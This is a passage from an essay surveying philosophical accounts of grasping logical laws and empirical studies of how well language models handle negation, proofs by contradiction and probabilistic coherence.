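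Behaviour is also easy to misread. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish performance on a test from the underlying competence. A model may succeed because it saw the test items in training or because a superficial cue happens to match the right answer, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that a model trained to predict text can only predict text, because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

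Their survey of research on grammar gives examples of good evidence for a skill. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although "cabinet" is the nearest noun. To rule out a shortcut, researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs are adjacent, and the models still handled sentences with many words between the two. In other experiments, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activations. The model became worse at agreement, which showed that it had been using that information.

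A comparable study of non-contradiction would vary the wording and the subject, put the two statements far apart, and include pairs that only look contradictory, such as reports about the same door at different times. If a model caught 99% of contradictions between neighbouring sentences but 60% of those forty pages apart, an ability theorist would say that its grasp of the law is partial. People also miss contradictions in long documents, so a person's command of the law can be imperfect even though the law itself has no exceptions. This counts against the objection that anyone who applies the law only sometimes hasn't understood it.

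### Competent speakers who reject a law

If understanding a logical law were the same as endorsing it, a researcher could test a model by asking whether the law is true, but Timothy Williamson argues that understanding does not even guarantee endorsement. His example is "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that seems very hard to reject, and he describes two people who understand it but do not accept it.

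Two imagined English speakers, Peter and Stephen, don't accept that "every vixen is a vixen" is true. Peter thinks that "every F is G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he concludes that the sentence is false. Stephen's theory of vagueness says that some creatures are borderline cases of "vixen" and that "if this is a vixen, it is a vixen" is neither true nor false of them. He concludes that the general sentence is neither true nor false. Both men may well be mistaken, but it would be strange to tell them that they don't understand "every", since they speak ordinary English, they can explain their reasons, and their opponents know exactly what they are denying.

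Real logicians do this as well. Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens sometimes fails. Before the 1980 American election, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. Whether or not this is a counterexample, McGee obviously knows what "if" means.

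In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, as Boghossian and Williamson summarise it, Williamson concludes that people who reject the supposedly essential inferences can still have a concept by understanding a word for it. An inferential-role theorist might reply that Williamson's examples, Peter and Stephen, still have the basic disposition to assent and that their theories merely suppress it. Williamson answers that an expert could lose even the disposition, as people lose other habits, and still understand the word. Boghossian objected that this did not address his point. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* points out that a strict link is only one way to connect understanding with assent. The link may be weaker, so that people who understand "not" make the standard inferences by default and depart from them only when they have a reason.

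The philosopher Graham Priest thinks some contradictions are true, a position he calls dialetheism. His best-known example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, things are again as it describes, so it is true. Priest concludes that it is both. He doesn't think this makes everything true, because he rejects explosion. He would refuse the last step of the argument that ended with trees on the moon, because on his view the truth of "the door is locked" doesn't guarantee that "the door is not locked" can be crossed off. He also doesn't believe that ordinary doors are both locked and not locked.

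Priest can endorse the formula ¬(p ∧ ¬p) even though he thinks some contradictions are true. In his Logic of Paradox, a statement can be true, false or both, and the negation of a statement that is both is also both. If p is both, then so are p ∧ ¬p and ¬(p ∧ ¬p). Anything that is both is at least true, so the formula is true in this case, as it is when p is only true or only false. A researcher who asked Priest and Aristotle whether they accept the formula would therefore get the same answer from both, although Aristotle held that no contradiction is true.

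Intuitionists are unorthodox about excluded middle. They think that asserting a mathematical statement requires a proof of it, and that asserting its negation requires a proof that it leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians have neither for many open conjectures, so intuitionists do not assert p ∨ ¬p across the board. But they do not deny it either, because the two basic rules for negation refute the denial:

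1. Assume ¬(p ∨ ¬p).
2. Assume p as well. Then p ∨ ¬p follows, which contradicts 1. So, by introduction, ¬p.
3. From ¬p, p ∨ ¬p follows, which contradicts 1 again.
4. So, by introduction, ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p).

A classical logician now cancels the double negation and derives the law of excluded middle. An intuitionist stops at line 4, because intuitionist logic allows the step from p to ¬¬p but not the step from ¬¬p to p.

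Inferential-role theorists can say that Priest and the intuitionists have their own concepts of negation, different from the classical one. In that case, though, these logicians and their critics seem to be discussing different concepts rather than disagreeing. On Williamson's view, both sides can mean the same thing by "not" and disagree about its logic, which is how the participants usually see the debate. But his view makes grasp harder to measure, because refusing any one inference doesn't prove that somebody lacks the concept.

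It is also possible to endorse a law without understanding it. A program that answers "yes" to every question will endorse all three laws. Unlike Nora, Priest knows what he is giving up. He can say which inferences fail if he is right, and why the liar is special and the door is not. An AI system that expresses doubts about excluded middle may understand it better than one that affirms it. Asking a system what else would have to change if the law failed reveals more about its understanding than asking whether it accepts the law.

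### What a denier of the law already relies on

In *Metaphysics, Book 4* (Gamma), Aristotle defends non-contradiction against people who reject it in words. He asks his opponent only to say something "significant both for himself and for another", because the opponent could complain that asking him to say that something is or is not begs the question. Suppose the opponent says "man" and means "two-footed animal". Then anything it is true to call a man must be a two-footed animal, so it cannot at the same time fail to be one. If the opponent insists that it can, "man" no longer picks out anything definite, and he has taken back what he said.

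The step from "has to be" to "cannot fail to be" uses the law, so the argument doesn't prove the law from neutral premises, and Aristotle doesn't claim that it does. The opponent supplies the starting point by speaking, and in Aristotle's words, "while disowning reason he listens to reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* adds that someone who consistently denied the law would also be unable to distinguish what a thing is from what it is like.

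Aristotle also argued from conduct. A man who thinks he should go to Megara walks there instead of staying at home, and if there is a well in his path, he doesn't walk into it. He evidently doesn't think that falling in is equally good and not good. Aristotle remarked that people do not necessarily believe what they say, and he used this example as evidence that people who deny the law of non-contradiction don't believe their own denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the medieval philosopher Avicenna recommended beating such people, since to them suffering and not suffering are the same.

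Neither argument refutes Priest, because he means something definite by "man" and avoids walking into wells. According to the encyclopedia, Aristotle defends the law against the claim that *all* contradictions are true, rather than the claim that *some* are, which is Priest's view.

Aristotle's standard requires a speaker to say something significant both for himself and for another. A language model's sentences are significant for another, because a reader who believes "the door is locked" will rule out that it is not. Whether they are significant for the model itself is disputed. A shop's "closed" sign means something to customers but nothing to the sign, and if a model is like the sign, Aristotle's argument applies only to its readers. If the model does mean something, it relies on the law whenever it makes a definite claim. But a five-year-old also relies on the law, as did Heraclitus,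 who was said to deny it. Aristotle's refutation establishes that speakers depend on the law, which requires much less than understanding it.

An AI system that acts can behave like the walker in Aristotle's Megara example. Suppose an agent controls the locks in a building, checks each door, and sends a lock command only to the unlocked ones. It treats the two cases differently, as the walker does with the well. But a robot vacuum cleaner also stops at the top of the stairs, and few people would say it believes anything about falling. Aristotle could infer the walker's thoughts from his actions because nobody doubted that the walker had thoughts.

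| Account | What it requires | Relevant evidence from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential role | Being disposed or committed to make the introduction and elimination inferences for "not" | Correct inferences with invented words and unfamiliar subjects; response to correction |
| Rational insight | Seeing that the law has to hold | Explanations in new cases, such as an invented operator, though calculation could also produce them |
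| Taking condition | Drawing a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it | An internal state that represents support or conflict, and answers that change when researchers remove it; for Boghossian, responsibility as well |
| Ability | A robust and flexible skill, which may be partial | Success rates across rewordings, long gaps and pairs that only look contradictory; experiments on what the answers depend on |
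| Williamson's alternative | Understanding the word "not", even while rejecting some standard inferences | Ordinary use of "not" across many conversations, whatever logic the system defends |
| Aristotle's refutation | Saying or doing something definite, which shows reliance on the law but not a grasp of it | Claims and actions that rule something out |

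## Do models use the concepts and laws they can define?

A model that has only memorised a definition should do badly when it has to use the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this with concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When the researchers asked it for text in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when they asked about those words, it said they didn't.

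### Potemkin understanding

Teachers judge a student's understanding from a few exam questions, and this usually works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a way of understanding a concept as a function that marks each relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0). The correct function is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any *human* way of understanding the concept that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a model might agree with f* on the whole keystone and still go wrong elsewhere, which an exam designed for people would not detect.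 The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

They used definitions as keystones. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each defined 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For every concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set three kinds of task:

- Classify: decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
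- Generate: produce an instance under extra conditions, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- Edit: change or complete an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, which means the models answered about 27% of the classification questions incorrectly and failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks.

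None of the 32 concepts is a logical law. The nearest are "paradox", a seemingly contradictory but true statement, and "enthymeme", an argument with an unstated premise. The averages also combine very different results across subjects. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its working, had a classification rate of 0.18 in game theory and 0.82 for psychological biases, or raw errors of 9% and 41%. For the biases, the correct answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists on a post from a Reddit forum. Disagreeing with them about whether a post shows "catastrophizing" is less clearly an error than offering a word that doesn't rhyme when asked for a rhyme. Some generating tasks in game theory required every number in a table of payoffs to be different, so a model could fail by repeating a number even if it understood the concept.

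### Models that reject their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether a model that misuses a concept has one stable but mistaken idea of it or several conflicting ones. They had nine models produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own example was an instance. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it offers two words as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then denies that they are one. On average, the models' answers conflicted with their own examples 11% of the time, which the researchers again doubled to give a score of 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which is trained to reason at length, scored 0.03.

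They took the disagreements as evidence of conflicting notions of the same concept. But some of the disagreements may arise because producing an example is harder than recognising one. A person can write a bad sonnet and then admit that it isn't a sonnet without having two concepts of a sonnet.

An automated version of the test started from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five more on the same concept, answer them, produce a subtly wrong version of each answer, and grade the results. One Claude model, made by Anthropic, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked its answer wrong. The average failure rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. The researchers call this a lower bound because the test misses mistakes that a model accepts when grading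 itself. However, a model could also fail by not making the altered answer wrong enough, which isn't clearly a failure to understand the concept. The rate for o3-mini was 0.66, so a model can agree with its own examples almost every time and still do badly on this test.

| Test | Published rate | Raw error or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |
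| Rejecting its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Automated test | 0.62 | 31% |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students memorise definitions without understanding them, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. It also objects that there is no human baseline and that doubling makes the numbers look worse, though it mistakenly halves the generating and editing rates too, which had not been doubled. The missing baseline is the most serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't set people the same tasks, and people too sometimes fail to apply rules they know. They have a better answer to the objection about definitions, because when they required several correct classifications as well as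 a correct definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun on the models of 2026, so these rates describe only earlier models. Newer studies have found related gaps with different measures. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, a 2026 study of cancer-treatment decisions, 3.1% to 9.1% of answers, depending on the model, named the correct next step in the reasoning but did not choose it in the final decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one, so a small gap does not show that a model decides well. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term was in the wrong context, but did not reliably judge definitions of it and rejected some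 correct ones.

Another failure concerns identity. If Tom's mother is Mary, then Mary is Tom's mother. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that learns such a fact from sentences in one direction often cannot use it in the other. It may correctly name a celebrity's mother yet fail to say whose mother that woman is. Models easily reverse such facts when they are in the prompt. So the network can reverse an identity, but training has stored the fact in a way that lets the model retrieve it from only one direction. The survey concludes that understanding in use is "real but uneven", which fits the view that understanding is a skill with degrees.

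### Applying a named rule

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models directly on logical rules in *LogicAsker*. They listed 34 basic rules of inference and equivalence, and extended them to 208 by adding words such as "all" and "some". A program then turned each rule into yes-or-no questions with varied names and activities, because familiar words can give an answer away. For example, suppose it is raining or Tom will play football, rain makes the floor wet, and the floor is dry. It follows that Tom will play football, but a model might answer "yes" only because dry floors and football often appear together in its training text. To make questions whose answer is "no", the program negated the conclusion of a valid argument, replaced it with something irrelevant, or used a known fallacy.

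Six models from that period answered between 78% and 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then generated new questions about the ten rules each model had done worst on, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 71%. The failure rates of 29% to 90% in their summary apply only to these weakest rules. An accuracy of 10% is far below what guessing would achieve, so a model that scores this badly is probably misreading a rule in the same way every time or favouring one answer. Most of the models had particular difficulty recognising fallacies.

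More recently, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied an AI agent playing poker. The agent estimated its chance of winning, compared this with the price of staying in the hand, and wrote down a rule: fold if the chance is lower than the price, raise if it is higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. It misapplied the rule in 13.9% of decisions. In a typical case, it had the numbers and the threshold right but described the hand as "marginal" or "weak" and chose a more cautious move than the rule required. Its action almost always matched its own conclusion, so the error came between the rule and the conclusion, as it did for Achilles, who wrote the rule in his notebook but did not thereby get from the rule to the case.

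The researchers then added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, and misapplications fell to 6.8%. The instruction could help because the agent already applied the rule correctly most of the time. Unlike Harry, who could not use "all" however often somebody explained it to him, the agent had the ability, but other considerations sometimes overrode it.

### Proof by contradiction

A proof by contradiction, or reductio ad absurdum, shows that an assumption leads to a contradiction and concludes that the assumption is false. This step uses the introduction rule for "not". A well-known example is the proof that the square root of 2 cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

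1. Assume that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor other than 1. Any fraction can be reduced to this form.
2. Squaring both sides gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so a is even too. Write a = 2c.
3. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even for the same reason.
4. So a and b have 2 as a common factor. But by step 1 they have no common factor other than 1.
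5. Therefore √2 is not a fraction.

Steps 1 to 3 are algebra. The move from step 4 to step 5 depends on the law of non-contradiction. Because a and b cannot both have and lack a common factor of 2, the assumption that led there must be rejected. Nora, who sees nothing wrong with accepting both a statement and its negation, could follow the algebra to step 4 but would then have no reason to reject the assumption.

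A system that can finish such proofs is therefore using the law and not just stating it, unless it is reciting a proof from memory. It may be doing so here, since this proof is in many textbooks. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, especially if a computer can check every line of the proof.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write such proofs. The problems contain only letters and logical symbols, so a model can't rely on facts about doors or football. The prompt explains a small proof language with named rules, including reductio and "from-false", another name for explosion. A program then checks the proof.

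One of their easier problems includes the premises E, B, and "either E and not E, or if B then F", and part of the task is to derive F. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, split the "either" into two cases. In the first, it identified "E and not E" as a contradiction, from which F follows trivially. In the second, it derived F from B and "if B then F" by modus ponens. Later in the same problem, it proved "not A" by assuming A and reaching a contradiction. The proof strategy was right, but the written proof failed the check because the model had misread how the language groups a string of "and"s.

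Because of errors like this, the researchers reported scores from two checkers. The strict one rejects any departure from the rules, while the lenient one repairs minor slips, such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B", and stops at the first serious error. They also wrote harder problems, in which a model may take any step that follows from at most five earlier lines.

| Model | Easier problems, strict | Easier problems, lenient | Harder problems, lenient |
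|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% |

GPT-4o, the model that failed to rhyme, was also one of the six tested in LogicAsker, where it answered about 92% of the questions correctly. Judging whether a conclusion follows is evidently much easier than writing a whole proof, especially when guessing gets half the marks. The difference between 15% and 99% is also a good reason not to apply GPT-4o's results to current models. Developers have released newer models than any in the table, so even these scores may be out of date.

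The harder problems are hard because the contradiction appears only when all the formulas are taken together, not because the problems are long. Suppose two pigeons must each land on a perch, no two pigeons share a perch, each occupied perch leads to a hole, and no two perches lead to the same hole. If there is only one hole, this is impossible. A person sees that by counting, but the model receives the problem as many small formulas that don't mention pigeons or numbers, each of which could be true on its own. In a similar family of problems, where the formulas encode "at least half" and "at most half", every model solved less than 40%.

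Some failures are elementary. In one long proof, GPT-5 inferred A8 from "A8 or not A6" and "not A6". This is like arguing that the door must be locked because either the door is locked or the light is off, and the light is off. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject faulty steps from their own proofs when they see those steps in isolation. On an ability view, the models have a skill that fails when the task is demanding, just as a chess player can overlook a move in a game that she would find at once in a puzzle book. If grasping a law instead means seeing that it has to hold, it is unclear why a model would lose that insight in the middle of a proof.

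Successes also need careful interpretation. In more than a dozen problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the letters as an encoded puzzle about colouring a network with three colours, and then reasoned about colours. Recovering the puzzle is impressive, but it let the model use prior knowledge of such puzzles, which the abstract letters were meant to prevent.

Mathematicians who want a computer to check their work often use Lean, a much larger proof language. A proof that passes Lean's check is correct whatever produced it, but someone has to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the intended theorem. Lean proofs are less useful for comparing how well models reason, because Lean has thousands of ready-made lemmas and proof commands, and a model that has seen little Lean code will do badly however well it reasons. Proofs in ordinary prose don't require experience with Lean, but no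 known algorithm can reliably grade them. A claim that a model has proved a new theorem in prose therefore remains unverified until experts have read the proof or someone has translated it into a language such as Lean.

### Reasoning without a law

Writing a reductio shows that a model uses non-contradiction, but it could be doing so out of habit. One way to check is to ask it to reason without a law. Similarly, if castling is forbidden in a chess game, a player who castles only out of habit will keep trying to do it. A player who knows castling as a rule can play without it and see what else changes, such as needing to protect her king in another way.

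Excluded middle is a good law to try this with, because intuitionist logic does without it. The proof that √2 is irrational is still valid without it, since it assumes that √2 is a fraction, derives a contradiction, and concludes that √2 is *not* a fraction, which is the ordinary introduction rule for "not". But the law is needed for the following proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so that is an example. An intuitionist objects that this proof assumes √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational without establishing which. A model that can suspend excluded middle should accept the first proof and reject the second.

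The test can also use bare formulas. A model working in intuitionist logic should be able to prove ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p) but should answer that p ∨ ¬p has no proof. It can support that answer with a countermodel, using a way of reading the logic that *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) traces to Kripke. The countermodel has two stages of inquiry. Nobody has established p at the earlier stage, but somebody has at the later one. "Not p" holds at a stage only if p is not established then or at any later stage. At the earlier stage neither p nor "not p" holds, so "p or not p" doesn't hold either. *Verified completeness in Henkin-style for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2023) includes a countermodel with two such stages written in Lean, so a computer could grade answers of this kind. The lenient scores in the table above wouldn't help, because that checker ignores the difference between p and ¬¬p,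 which are equivalent in classical logic but not in intuitionist logic.

Explosion can be dropped too, as in paraconsistent logics and in minimal logic, which *A Closer Look at Some Recent Proof Compression-Related Claims* (2022) describes as intuitionist logic without it. F would then no longer follow from "E and not E" in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof, so the first case would stay open and the derivation of F would fail. A model that had only learned to dismiss contradictory cases would probably still dismiss this one.

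Published tests of whether models can follow a given system of logic on request are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), which compared models' verdicts on syllogisms with those of traditional and modern logic. Traditional logic allows the inference from "all unicorns have horns" to "some unicorns have horns", but modern logic doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. Prompting models to write out their reasoning moved them only part of the way towards modern logic, and reinforcement learning did not make all of them follow it rigorously. These results suggest that a model can mix the two systems by default, but they don't show whether it could follow either one when told to.

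Researchers can also leave the unusual logic to other software. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen (2025) built a paraconsistent reasoning program that prompts a language model on whether it can verify or refute a simple statement. If the model does both, the program records the conflict and continues without inferring every other statement from it. The combined system tolerates contradictions, but the program applies the rules, so this is no evidence that the language model could do so alone.

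If someone ran the test, a model might pass it through a second habit. Textbooks on intuitionist logic are in the training text, so the model might have learned to continue differently whenever the word "intuitionist" appears. To rule this out, a researcher could allow an unfamiliar combination of rules under an invented name and check whether the model stops proving exactly the theorems that depend on the omitted rules.

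For some laws, a failure would be hard to interpret because a model needs those laws to follow any instruction. As with Harry and Nora, a model could not apply "make no inferences from 'all' to an instance" without making such an inference. It also could not obey "ignore non-contradiction" without treating "allowed" and "not allowed" as incompatible.

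## Do models treat a statement and its negation as incompatible?

One way to test this is to ask an AI system how likely it is that a door is locked and then, in a separate conversation, how likely it is that the door is not locked. Non-contradiction and excluded middle together require the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the system answers 0.9 and 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which breaks the norm that follows from non-contradiction. A sum below 1 would break the norm that follows from excluded middle.

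### What the numbers measure

Betting can measure how bad 0.9 and 0.8 are. Suppose the system treats its probabilities as fair prices. It will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the door is locked, and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not. Only one ticket pays out, so the system spends $1.70 to get back $1, losing 70 cents whether or not the door is locked. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is immune to Dutch books exactly when it is coherent, meaning that it follows the rules of probability.

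*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against it with total stakes of one dollar. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.8, the guaranteed profit is 35 cents, made by selling the model half of a one-dollar ticket on each. This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, which is to lower both by 0.35, to 0.55 and 0.45.

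Counting contradictory verdicts can give a different impression from checking whether the probabilities sum to 1. With probabilities of 0.9 for "locked" and 0.3 for its negation, the sum is off by 0.2, but both answers favour "locked". With 0.52 and 0.51, the sum is off by only 0.03, but a program that treats anything above 0.5 as "yes" would record a contradiction. A sum of exactly 1 can also mislead, because a system that always answers 1 or 0 has fewer ways to get the sum wrong. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found that a seven-billion-parameter model came close to coherence partly by being almost certain about most questions.

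The question also has to be about truth. The probabilities that a language model will write "The door is locked" or "The door is not locked" as its next sentence add up to less than 1, because it might write "Anna went home" instead. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) uses this fact in a proof that language models must make logical errors. But the proof relies on treating the probability of a sentence as the model's confidence in what the sentence says. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question about truth, as in the earlier example, avoids this problem.

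Asking whether a statement is true is also different from asking whether it follows from some premises. Suppose the caretaker's log mentions only the front door. It doesn't follow from the log that the back door is locked, nor does it follow that the back door is not locked. A model that answers "no" to both questions is correct, because excluded middle implies that the back door is either locked or not, but not that the log shows which. Counting the two "no"s as a failure would therefore penalise a correct response. Asher and Bhar separate the cases by asking whether a statement *can be true* given the premises and whether it *can be false*. If both answers are yes, neither the statement nor its negation follows from the premises.

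"Not" can also mean "there is no record of it". For example, people conclude that there is no bus at three in the morning because the timetable doesn't list one. When a prompt doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, models don't consistently use one. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), the two strongest models' answers fitted this "no record" reading on 90 of 120 prompts, but a rival reading fitted equally many.

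### Early failures with negation

Some of the older evidence comes from BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained it from scratch on invented facts so that they knew exactly what its training data contained. In one experiment, the facts followed a rule about opposites, so "Jupiter is big" implied "Jupiter is not small". BERT completed 99.98% of the training facts correctly but only 20.5% of new facts that followed from the rule. It had memorised the examples without learning the rule, though it did learn the rule when the researchers cut the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125.

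The experiment tested a made-up rule as much as it tested negation, because "big" and "small" are contraries, and outside the experiment a planet that is not small may be medium-sized. Researchers also look for a cruder failure, in which "not" makes no difference to the answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) scores whether a model repeats its original answer when the question is negated.

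### Rewording the question

Current models do much better on plain negation, but less well when several negations pile up. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. One base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The rewordings include:

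- asking whether the ground is *not* wet, which should reverse the answer;
- asking whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, which should leave the answer unchanged;
- replacing the "if" statement with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", which is logically equivalent.

A model counts as consistent on a family of questions only if it answers all five correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, each answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families and GPT-5.4-mini on only 60.3%. The most consistent model, o4-mini, reached 96.9%.

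This score mixes accuracy with consistency, and some of the gap is arithmetic. A model that got 97% of questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would get all five right in about 86% of families. GPT-5.4's errors were clustered, though. In nested negation, where a question may put three "not"s in front of "cats are mammals", it was consistent on only 50% of families. When a reworded question was just about the negation of the original, GPT-5.4 got both right 98.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 94.6%. This comparison is the closest to the law of non-contradiction, because losing track of three "not"s is a different mistake from accepting both a statement and its negation.

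Gu and Chen also ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting on high, so that it worked through a problem at length before answering.

| Type of question | Consistent families, reasoning off | Consistent families, reasoning on high |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Fallacies with "if" | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |
| All seven categories | 86.6% | 86.6% |

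Reasoning fixed most of GPT-5.4's problems with negation, but its overall result did not improve because it answered "cannot be determined" too often on questions about "all" and "some". It gave that answer to 119 of the 250 questions in that category, and was wrong each time. These answers are errors but not contradictions, so a system could become more consistent simply by abstaining more often. For GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised overall consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling the models in the prompt to think step by step made almost no difference.

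### Adding up the probabilities

In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Li, He and Li tested whether the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. They compared Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model whose parameters are public. The test used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For the sentence pairs, the labels were "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The researchers asked "Is it true that the label is entailment?" and, separately, whether it is true that the label is *not* entailment. Answering "no" to both cannot be correct, because the "neutral" label covers the cases that the premises leave open.

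Qwen's probabilities were obtained in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer and by asking it to write down a number.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | "No" to both, out of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

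Qwen seriously violates excluded middle when its probabilities are read from the first token, rejecting both statements in 41% of pairs. When it writes its probabilities as numbers, it violates non-contradiction instead, but less severely. The network and the questions were the same, so Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence depends partly on how one extracts the probability. When they replaced "not entailment" with "either neutral or contradiction", which means the same here, the first-token probabilities were even further below what they should have been, so the word "not" was not the main cause.

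Jev is still incoherent despite its better score, because its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average when the researchers asked about each label separately. The study also has no general control for paraphrase. Jev's answers to the two wordings of "not entailment" and its counterparts differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its deviation on negation, so some of that deviation may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Extended reasoning had helped GPT-5.4 with nested negation, but the researchers turned it off for Qwen.

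*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) asked GPT-5 to play 553 participants in an earlier survey and estimate each candidate's chance of winning particular states in the 2020 American election. Its probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state added up to almost exactly 1, with an average deviation of 0.00004. But the questions contained no negation, because they used "Biden wins Ohio" in place of "Trump does not win Ohio". GPT-5 could also see its last seven answers, and the six single-state questions came first, so after giving Trump a 70% chance in Ohio, it could have subtracted to get 30% for Biden. It was less consistent when judging two results together. In 18.8% of those judgments, it rated the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts, although a combination can never be more likely than either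 part.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a new conversation, so a model could not see its earlier answers. The questions were about a stock's next-day return, given its previous 60 returns, and covered 14 overlapping events and their complements. Across 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the guaranteed profit per dollar from betting against a model's inconsistent answers ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in forecast accuracy.

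Most of the follow-up experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15:

- It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of its incoherence.
- Irrelevant remarks made it less coherent. One was that the user's phone battery was at 70%.
- Asking about an event and its complement in the same message made it more coherent, and asking about all 14 events at once removed almost all the incoherence.
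- Asking about two events that were not complements in the same message made it *less* coherent, so answering two questions at once is not what helps.

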